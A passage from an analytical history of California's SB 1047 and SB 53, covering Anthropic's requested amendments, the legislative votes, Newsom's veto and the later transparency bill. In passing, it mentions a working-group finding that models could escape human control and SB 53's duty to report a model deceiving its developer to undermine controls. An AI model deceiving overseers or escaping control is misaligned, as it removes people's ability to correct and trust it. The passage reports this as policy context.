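Accepting liability for other people's misuse was a real concession for a developer. Anthropic explained that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. It hoped this approach would also appeal to sceptics, who could, "at their own peril", skip precautions against risks they didn't believe in.

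The companies would also be putting other people at risk. A company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, whether its model does $20 billion of damage or $500 billion, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the worst disasters. Compensation also can't undo mass deaths. And managers who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will give little weight to being sued over one, although their companies are the ones a safety law most needs to influence.

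In June, supporters of earlier enforcement had argued against waiting for concrete harms. Committee staff quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which warned that waiting would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Wiener cited data privacy and social media as areas where legislators had made that mistake.

The main disagreement was whether a regulator could recognise inadequate precautions before they failed. A regulator might well struggle to judge a sophisticated testing plan, but it would not need much expertise to notice that a company had done no tests at all. Cost was less disputed. Chris Painter of METR told the committee that safety testing then took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. Anthropic called its own framework a reasonable burden for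 companies of that size.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained the August changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares each request in Anthropic's July letter with his account and with the final text that the California Legislature passed. It has 17 rows because two of the letter's fifteen bullet points contained two requests each. Anthropic presented the first seven requests as its main changes and the other ten as minor.

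"Adopted" means the final text did essentially what Anthropic wanted, "partly adopted" means it did some of what Anthropic wanted, and "refused" means it did not make the change.

| Request, 23 July | Amendments, 15 August | Final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat | Much the same, but the state can seek a court order over any violation | Partly adopted |
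| Make the quality of a safety framework a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Added; "reasonable care" also replaces "reasonable assurance" | Four factors, "relevant but not conclusive" | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished | No Division | Adopted |
| Give the Government Operations Agency power to raise the computing threshold | Agency takes over thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors | Agency can move the threshold up or down and keeps the other powers | Partly adopted |
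| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped | No pricing rule | Adopted |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | No change listed | Checks remain | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the framework | No such limit listed | Also covers dangerous models where the employer has broken no law | Refused |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Specific tests due before release, not before training | Same, but outsiders must be able to repeat the tests | Partly adopted |
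| Remove wording that might block outside testing of an untested model | No change listed | Pre-release duties do not apply to "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Perjury removed | Signed statement of compliance, without perjury | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" | No change listed | No exclusion, but an exception for duties that conflict with a federal contract | Refused |
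| Remove the catch-all for other grave harms | No change listed | Catch-all remains | Refused |
| Publish a redacted framework and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing with the state | Publish it and send it to the Attorney General | Same, and the Attorney General can demand the full version | Partly adopted |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors can rely on the developer's reporting process | Contractors still may not silence or punish whistleblowers | Partly adopted |
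| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Permanent $10 million threshold | $10 million and a computing threshold, with no 10% rule | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Deletion no longer a named remedy | No storage rule; courts can order other relief they find appropriate | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No change listed | 72 hours | Refused |

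The legislature adopted five requests, partly adopted seven and refused five. This fits Anthropic's own description of the amended bill, in a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024).

### Why the count misleads

A simple count gives removing price lists the same weight as limiting enforcement. Anthropic cared most about pre-harm enforcement and the new agency, and it gained a lot on both. On penalties, the legislature arguably went further than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state enforce the duty to publish a framework even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a court order against a company that published nothing, but could seek a civil penalty based on the model's training cost only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

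But Anthropic also failed to get an important part of what it asked for, which is not clear from "partly adopted" in the first row. It wanted companies to decide what their frameworks contained, but the final text kept nine requirements for the contents, along with a duty to take reasonable care and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text also did not limit penalties to catastrophes, since injury to one person or damage to property could be enough.

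Wiener gave up little by adopting some of the requests. According to Calvin, existing law on false documents still covered developers' statements after the perjury provision was removed. The factors for judging reasonable care closely resemble the jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division was supposed to propose. Those instructions would already have compared a developer's framework with those of its competitors. Anthropic's request moved the idea from optional advice for courts into the statute.

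The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning would have had less effect than it appears to. To become responsible for a model by fine-tuning it, someone would have had to spend more than $10 million and use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds suggest, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, three times the dollar threshold. The $10 million figure would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper or the state lowered the computing threshold.

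The new wording also contained an apparent drafting mistake. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although cheap modifications had worried committee staff in June. Developers still had to explain in their frameworks how they tested for the risks of later modification.

A few verdicts are debatable. The abolition of the Division could count as "partly adopted", because another agency took over its main powers, and the same verdict might fit military operations, given the exception for federal contracts. Changes like these would alter the totals slightly but would not make Anthropic a clear winner or loser.

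### Who else asked for the changes

Wiener publicly credited Anthropic for the amendments but did not attribute any particular clause to it. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quotes his statement of 15 August that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic requested but addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". This is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the August amendments as a whole, but much weaker evidence for any single row of the table.

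Calvin, by contrast, credited conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, and did not name Anthropic. Both men had reasons for their emphasis, since Wiener wanted a frontier developer's approval and a sponsor would want the bill to look broadly supported.

Other parties had asked for several of the same changes:

- **Perjury.** CalChamber objected to potential criminal liability in June. AI companies had also been warning loudly that startup founders could go to jail, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.
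- **The Frontier Model Division.** Irwin wanted to reduce its tasks, and CalChamber objected to its powers.
- **Uniform pricing.** Calvin attributes the removal to feedback from startups and larger companies.
- **Fine-tuning.** Calvin presents the new threshold as protection for open-source developers. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) also describes the amendments as an attempt to accommodate them, and notes earlier criticism from the startup investor Y Combinator and many AI startups.

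Most of the pressure to protect people who modify existing models probably came from open-source developers and startups. The $10 million figure may have come from Anthropic, which proposed it in a letter three weeks before Wiener adopted it. Without the other letters from that summer, it is impossible to say whether anyone else suggested it.

Anthropic plausibly influenced the change to testing plans too. It had argued that developers could not describe every later test before starting a training run that could last months. Calvin similarly explained the amendment by saying that testing is iterative and developers might not be able to specify it upfront. But Daylami had also complained in June about "impossible pre-training requirements", so Anthropic was not alone in this objection either.

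The amendments limited the penalties available before harm occurred, but section 22606 of the final text still allowed the Attorney General to sue over any violation. News reports exaggerated this concession on enforcement. Crouse wrote that Anthropic had succeeded in removing language about legal action by the Attorney General, and Platformer reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

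### Changes that made the bill stricter

Some of the August amendments strengthened the bill. Earlier versions required developers to send their safety frameworks and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill also required developers to publish them, with redactions only for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, and let the Attorney General demand the full versions. Anthropic, a frontier developer, had asked for published frameworks and was therefore partly responsible for one of the bill's stronger transparency rules.

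The rules for auditors also became binding. The Government Operations Agency had to write regulations, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face civil penalties.

The audit requirements also changed between June and the final text. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would need one every year. However, the final text no longer required an auditor's certificate before a developer could release a model. The agency had until January 2027 to write its regulations, so the first year of audits might have taken place without them.

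Calvin lists two other changes that Wiener had promised the Assembly committee. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety. The exemption for publicly available information now applied only to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. A model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would not be exempt just because each paper was public.

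His list includes the power to publish whistleblowers' reports, but the June text had already given that power to the Attorney General.

### Anthropic's letter of 21 August

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes the company requested, and it kept to that position. In the letter to Newsom, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this", and he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

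Amodei listed three main benefits of the bill. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and be honest about them, tying liability to the quality of a framework would encourage precautions, and developers would have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought that companies like Anthropic could probably manage the burden of complying, and that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years.

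Amodei still worried about how the audits would work. Developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, but auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its broad duty of reasonable care, under rules written by the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic feared that if the agency wrote those rules badly, the audits could bring back some of the prescriptive regulation the company had opposed. Amodei also repeated the company's objections to the cloud checks, the reporting deadline and the whistleblower rules. The legislature amended the bill once more, on 22 August, but kept all of these provisions in the text it passed.

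In the letter, Amodei also softened Anthropic's argument against pre-harm enforcement. He wrote that prescriptive rules could make more sense once the industry had established best practices, perhaps within two or three years. He acknowledged that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval. Anthropic was therefore objecting more to the timing of detailed rules than to the principle of having them.

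### Did the amendments gut the bill or repair it?

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the August changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. Platformer called the changes "significant concessions" to industry. Calvin thought they clarified and narrowed liability while still protecting the public.

The amendments kept most of the bill's duties. Developers still had to write a safety framework, be able to shut down models under their control, test models before releasing them, hire auditors and report incidents. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was smaller than it sounds, because the June text had specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

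What changed most was what the state could do if a developer ignored those duties and nothing had gone wrong yet:

| Situation | June text | Anthropic's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes no safety framework, and no harm follows | Penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour | The state enforces the duty to have one | Possible court order, but no penalty without an imminent threat |
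| A developer follows a weak framework, and no harm follows | The same penalty, if the framework breaks the bill's rules | No action without an imminent catastrophic risk | Possible court order, but no penalty without an imminent threat |
| A weak framework contributes to a catastrophe | Penalty and damages | The developer shares liability | Penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and damages |

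These penalties are for a first violation, and both versions of the bill allowed up to 30% for later ones. Under the final text, the maximum first-violation penalty for a developer that spent $200 million on computing would have been $20 million, not including any damages.

Before the August amendments, Wiener was already describing the bill as if the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. The amendments brought the penalties closer to that description, so he may not have seen the change as much of a sacrifice.

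The amended bill kept its main duties and gained public reporting, so "gutted" is too strong, but "repaired" ignores the loss of the penalties that would have given a careless company a financial reason to comply before an accident. How much that loss mattered depends on how readily courts would have issued orders instead, and Anthropic and Calvin disagreed about this. Anthropic thought the Attorney General kept "broad authority" to enforce the whole bill through such orders before any harm occurred. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which he called a high but reachable bar. If Calvin was right, the state would have struggled to act against a company that skipped its tests but whose model showed no obvious sign of danger.

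## The votes on SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047 won every vote that legislators took on it. Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* and LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) record the results up to July.

| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, to put the bill on the suspense file | 7–0 |
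| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, to pass it | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Passed with amendments |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, to accept the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

Some sources give other counts for the last two votes. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41–9 in one place and 41–16 in another. Wiener's office announced an Assembly vote of 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and a Senate vote of 29–9. The Assembly lets members add or change votes later the same day if the outcome stays the same, so early counts are often wrong. The bill needed exactly 41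 votes, so some members may have preferred to add their support once it had enough to pass, though others may just have been out of the room.

### How the bill passed

Most of the heavy opposition came after the Senate voted. Nine industry associations opposed the bill in April, but online anger "exploded" only after the May vote, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI wrote their letters in August. CalMatters lists four minutes of discussion on the Senate floor in May and fifteen on the Assembly floor in August.

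As chair of the Senate Budget Committee, Wiener was also well placed to get a bill through, and he kept amending the text to reduce opposition. He told KQED that he made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. The bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, so legislators could tell almost every company in their districts that it did not apply to them.

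The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, gave legislators a broad set of allies. Their release after the veto listed the California Federation of Labor Unions and unions representing service workers (SEIU), food workers (UFCW), ironworkers (the Iron Workers) and actors (SAG-AFTRA). It also listed more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and a few AI startups, such as Imbue. The sponsors offered journalists interviews with the actors Mark Ruffalo and Sean Astin. The unions probably mattered more than the actors in a legislature that Democrats control, though no legislator seems to have said that either influenced their vote.

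In their list, the sponsors counted "77% of California voters", a poll result, as part of the coalition. They also wrote that Anthropic thought the bill "good on balance", though the company had said it was not certain.

Elon Musk supported the bill even though it could have regulated his own company, the frontier developer xAI. Two days before the Assembly vote, he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other.

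### What the companies and investors argued

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they thought it might hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Jason Kwon argued that biological, chemical and nuclear threats were matters of national security. He said that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce talent. He wanted states to work on problems such as hiring bias and deepfakes instead.

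Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He said they would support the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. He did not describe any of them as requiring developers to test their models, so relying on federal rules instead of SB 1047 meant having no binding rules for the time being.

The investors focused on economic harm. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's technological lead. In June, Y Combinator warned two Assembly committee chairs that the bill could "undermine competition".

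Trade associations and think tanks also attacked the premise. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists eight signatories, including the Bay Area Council and the Chamber of Progress. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the software industry association SIIA and its allies, followed on 30 August.

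R Street Institute's earlier *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made a better technical point. It argued that because computing gets cheaper quickly, a company that spent just over $100 million training a model would be regulated, while a competitor could match that model six months later for less without being regulated.

### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that it neglected proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. She liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

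Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered four days later that he had not heard her concerns before. He listed nine other California bills on problems such as deepfakes and automated decisions, and explained that the state legislature usually deals with one issue per bill. He cited draft federal guidance on dangerous models as evidence that standards were emerging. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

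On 15 August Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other Californian Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a separate statement. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and usually an ally of Wiener's, also wanted more work done on it.

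An Assembly committee amended the bill on the same day as the eight members' letter, so Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. They praised the new public reporting rules and dropped Lofgren's earlier complaint about "kill switches", but they still opposed the bill. They argued that someone could release a dangerous open model in another state and Californians could download it. They preferred to prevent biological weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but that the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

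Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied to the House members in *Setting the Record Straight*. He was surprised that a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

The NetChoice coalition, OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all cited the politicians' letters in their own. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff regularly consulted industry and venture capital, along with academics and civil society. These ties make it hard to separate the companies' influence on Newsom from that of the members of Congress.

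### The veto message, reason by reason

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for a law. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve or thought the state had no role in national security risks. He added that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". OpenAI and Lofgren got the veto they wanted, but Newsom rejected their shared argument that regulation should be left to the federal government.

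Newsom first objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Taken literally, this is an argument for a broader law. The earlier coalition had criticised the same threshold but wanted less regulation. Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill deliberately focused on the largest models because they had the most potential for both benefit and harm.

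Newsom had a point here, since only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. Assembly staff later cited a drug-discovery system in their analysis of SB 53, and it was a small, specialised model of the kind SB 1047 would have missed.

Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether people would use a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use would mean lighter rules for harmless uses of large models but new rules for risky uses of small ones, which could affect far more companies. Andrew Ng and the NetChoice coalition had also wanted lawmakers to focus on misuse. Wiener's reply to Lofgren applies here too, since one of the bills he listed, AB 2930, dealt with automated decisions.

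This objection applies better to discrimination in hiring than to biological weapons. A general-purpose model that can answer customer complaints can also help somebody design a pathogen, so its developer cannot know in advance that it will perform only basic functions.

The third reason was a lack of evidence. Newsom wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which presumably means measuring how quickly models are becoming dangerous. Lofgren had made the same complaint. She supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same seven words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Someone in his office had probably read her letter or a document quoting it, such as the newsletter in which CalChamber (2024) reprinted that sentence. The shared wording doesn't show that her letter changed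 his decision.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd." His letter to Lofgren had cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. But this evidence was mostly expert judgement about the near future, and Newsom was asking for measurements. Neither Wiener nor Newsom explained how much evidence would be enough to act on.

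Finally, Newsom wanted rules that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy". The bill already provided for some of this. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, and the Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations. Newsom mentioned the board, but described it as overseeing the development of models and didn't discuss the yearly updates. Wiener had also argued that the law could evolve because it referred to federal standards and industry best practice instead of fixing detailed rules.

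Newsom left several of the opponents' favourite arguments out of his veto message. He did not mention open models, shutdowns, liability for other people's misuse or companies leaving the state, and he referred only briefly to "curtailing" innovation. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors", although Wiener had just weakened the bill's penalties. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description, but both criticisms can be true, since a law can cover too little and still be too strict on what it covers.

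### Why did Newsom veto it?

The sponsors blamed company lobbying. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Most of the industry wanted a veto, and OpenAI had sent Newsom a copy of its letter. But Newsom had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, and Wiener had told Lofgren that many of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed other AI bills too. Industry opposition was therefore not always enough to secure a veto. Supporters also lobbied, and by the sponsors' count more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September.

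The evidence for pressure from party leaders is slightly better. Eight House members asked Newsom for a veto directly, Pelosi opposed the bill publicly, and he repeated a phrase of Lofgren's. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren noted that she had also asked for a framework based on "empirical data". Some people suspected Pelosi of a private motive. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) noted a Politico report that Wiener might run for her seat, possibly against her daughter. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Whatever her motive, her opposition gave Newsom political cover for the veto.

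Governor Newsom's political ambitions are the weakest explanation for the veto. People already discussed him as a possible presidential candidate, so he had reason to keep wealthy technology donors happy, but he also had reason to sign a bill that was popular in most polls. His ambitions could therefore explain either decision, and no document from the time connects the veto to his plans.

Newsom may simply have disliked the bill's design. He gave specific reasons, and at least one was sound. Wiener said he would have welcomed hearing them while there was still time to amend the bill, which implies that the governor's office had not raised them. But Newsom generally does not comment on pending legislation, so his silence is weak evidence that he invented the objections later.

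A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had two features he had objected to in SB 1047: it used a computing threshold, and it applied regardless of the setting in which people use a model. Either he had changed his mind about both or they had not been decisive. SB 53 dropped the general duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement, which suggests that he objected mainly to how much SB 1047 demanded of developers. That would be a real objection to the bill's design, and also the one the companies cared about most. Newsom most likely shared some of the industry's worries about the bill, and opposition from prominent Democrats probably made it easier for him to act on them.

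### Persuading a legislature and persuading a governor

In the legislature, the sponsors' bill had an author who could trade amendments for support. Opponents there usually have to win changes to individual clauses, as Anthropic did, or persuade enough members to defeat the whole bill. Lofgren and Eshoo tried to defeat it by writing to Rivas, but the Assembly passed it nine days later.

Governor Newsom had to accept or reject the whole bill, and its sponsors could no longer change it. Opponents only had to persuade him to veto it, even if his reasons differed from theirs. In August, when the state had budget trouble, Wiener had tried to head off Newsom's objections by dropping a proposed state agency from the bill, but Newsom's veto message did not mention the budget.

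The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough to override the veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Voting for a bill is also less risky when legislators know the governor may veto it. Some of the 48 may have voted yes to please the unions or Wiener while expecting a veto, so probably fewer members were determined to see SB 1047 become law than voted for it.

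## From the veto to SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a law based on evidence and appointed a group of researchers to gather it. Senator Wiener began again in January 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. He added safety rules for frontier developers in July, three weeks after the researchers reported, and dropped many of their details in September.

### The working group and its report

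Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024. He asked it for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom's veto message had used nearly the same words to describe what SB 1047 lacked.

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not easily dismiss the group as supporters of SB 1047 under another name.

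The group published a draft in March 2025 and took public comments. Anthropic was among those that responded to the draft. The group reported that one theme in the comments was that outside evaluation of AI models was an immature field with no agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this summary.

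In the final report, dated 17 June, the group wrote that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices with biological and other weapons and could escape human control. Some of the evidence came from the developers. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an internal early warning for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The empirical evidence Newsom wanted therefore depended partly on companies choosing to publish their test results, which was a reason to require publication.

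The group also drew on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, and energy companies had documented possible long-term harms in internal simulations that no independent body examined. The group concluded that policymakers needed access to what AI developers knew and that outsiders needed to check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

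### From recommendations to clauses

Several of the group's recommendations have a counterpart in SB 53:

| Subject | Working group's recommendation | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks, safeguards and how the two relate | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may |
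| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act |
| Third-party assessment | Outside evaluation is "essential" | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators |

The transparency rules match the report most closely. In a letter that committee staff reprinted in July, a supporter traced some required parts of the safety framework to the report and others to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Nobody had credited university researchers with a particular clause of SB 1047. The supporter did not say in the letter who drafted the SB 53 clauses.

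The bill followed the group's recommendations less closely in September. The group wanted developers to disclose their "safety cases", the arguments that a model is safe enough. Wiener's July text required a developer to explain why it was releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no such duty in its September summary of the bill.

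On incident reporting, the group pointed to fields where governments collect reports of equipment failures and near misses. SB 53 leaves out most near misses. The main exception is that developers must report when a model deceives them to undermine their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

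SB 1047 would already have protected employees who reported dangers that broke no law, so the working group gave Wiener a new justification for that clause rather than the idea for it.

Third-party assessment is the weakest match. The group argued that outside assessors could far outnumber a company's own staff, bring more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. Committee staff used this argument in July to justify mandatory audits. But the audits would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan, while the group's argument was mostly about finding dangers the company had missed.

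SB 53 also departed from the report by using a revenue threshold to decide which companies to regulate. The group had warned against relying on company size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

### The spring bill and the July expansion

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Through the spring it covered only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren had praised. The Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Later committee analyses still show the 37–0 vote at the top, but that vote did not cover any rules about safety frameworks.

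Wiener added those rules on 8 July. The timing was good because the working group had just reported and the US Senate had recently dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Encode AI (2025) described the new text as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Its press release includes statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting this version of SB 53, the most ambitious so far.

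The July text applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers had to publish their safety plans "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. They also had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. The Attorney General could redefine which developers the law covered. The text left the penalty amounts blank and did not require audits.

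The Assembly privacy committee made the bill stricter on 16 July, with Wiener's agreement. Its staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They also noted that the New York legislature had just passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act. Their amendments included:

- annual independent audits of whether developers followed their safety plans, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the market
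- disclosure of the capability thresholds that developers use to decide when a model has become dangerous
- disclosure of whether a developer could shut down a model under its control, without a duty to be able to do so
- penalties that rose with the danger and with whether the developer knew what it was doing, and 30 days to correct the least serious violations.

The committee also exempted developers with revenue of $100 million or less. Staff noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a proposal for transparency rules, published on 7 July. This is the best-documented link between a company's public proposal and a number in SB 53, but the figure stayed in the bill for less than two months.

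### The thirteen cuts in September

The Assembly amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September. Committee staff then listed 13 ways it had narrowed since July. The table explains each one and gives the closest request from either the opposition letters that staff quoted in July or OpenAI's August letter to Newsom. "Coalition" means CalChamber and the technology trade associations that wrote with it.

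| Subject | After the July amendments | September text | Closest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None required | None quoted |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million | OpenAI wanted smaller developers exempted, but gave no figure |
| Models covered | A large developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold | Only models above 10^26 operations | Coalition wanted a focus on advanced, high-risk models |
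| Updating who is covered | Attorney General makes regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Coalition objected to the Attorney General's power |
| Definitions | Separate lists of "dangerous capabilities" and catastrophic risks | One definition of catastrophic risk | Coalition wanted simpler, unified terms |
| Exemptions | None listed | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity and falls in share value | Coalition asked for the first two |
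| Safety plans and reports | Detailed, with the same rules for all covered developers | More general, with only basic facts required from smaller frontier developers | Coalition wanted less detail and wider use of existing model cards |
| Incidents | Any theft of a model | Theft that causes death or injury | Coalition wanted clearer triggers |
| False statements | Banned if material | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable | Coalition wanted to ban only intentional or reckless ones |
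| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | None quoted |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only | Coalition did not want contractors defined as employees |
| Local rules | Left alone | SB 53 overrides city and county rules on frontier models | None quoted |
| Risks from internal use | Developers publish their assessments | Developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Coalition wanted more protection for confidential information |

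The new definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it no longer includes a model that helps a person carry one out. Removing contractors excludes auditors and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), who are among the outsiders most likely to notice a problem.

Staff did not list the changes that made the bill stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Low-revenue companies that train frontier models, which the July amendments had exempted, now had to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about their models.

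### Who asked for the cuts

The timing explains why the removal of the audits can't be traced to any letter. CalChamber and its allies wrote on 12 July, four days before the committee added the audits to the bill. The audits were gone by September, so the coalition had no reason to mention them in its next letter. The cut to the $10 million penalty is also hard to trace, because the bill specified no amount when the coalition first wrote. Whoever asked for these cuts probably did so between mid-July and early September, in private or in letters that staff did not quote.

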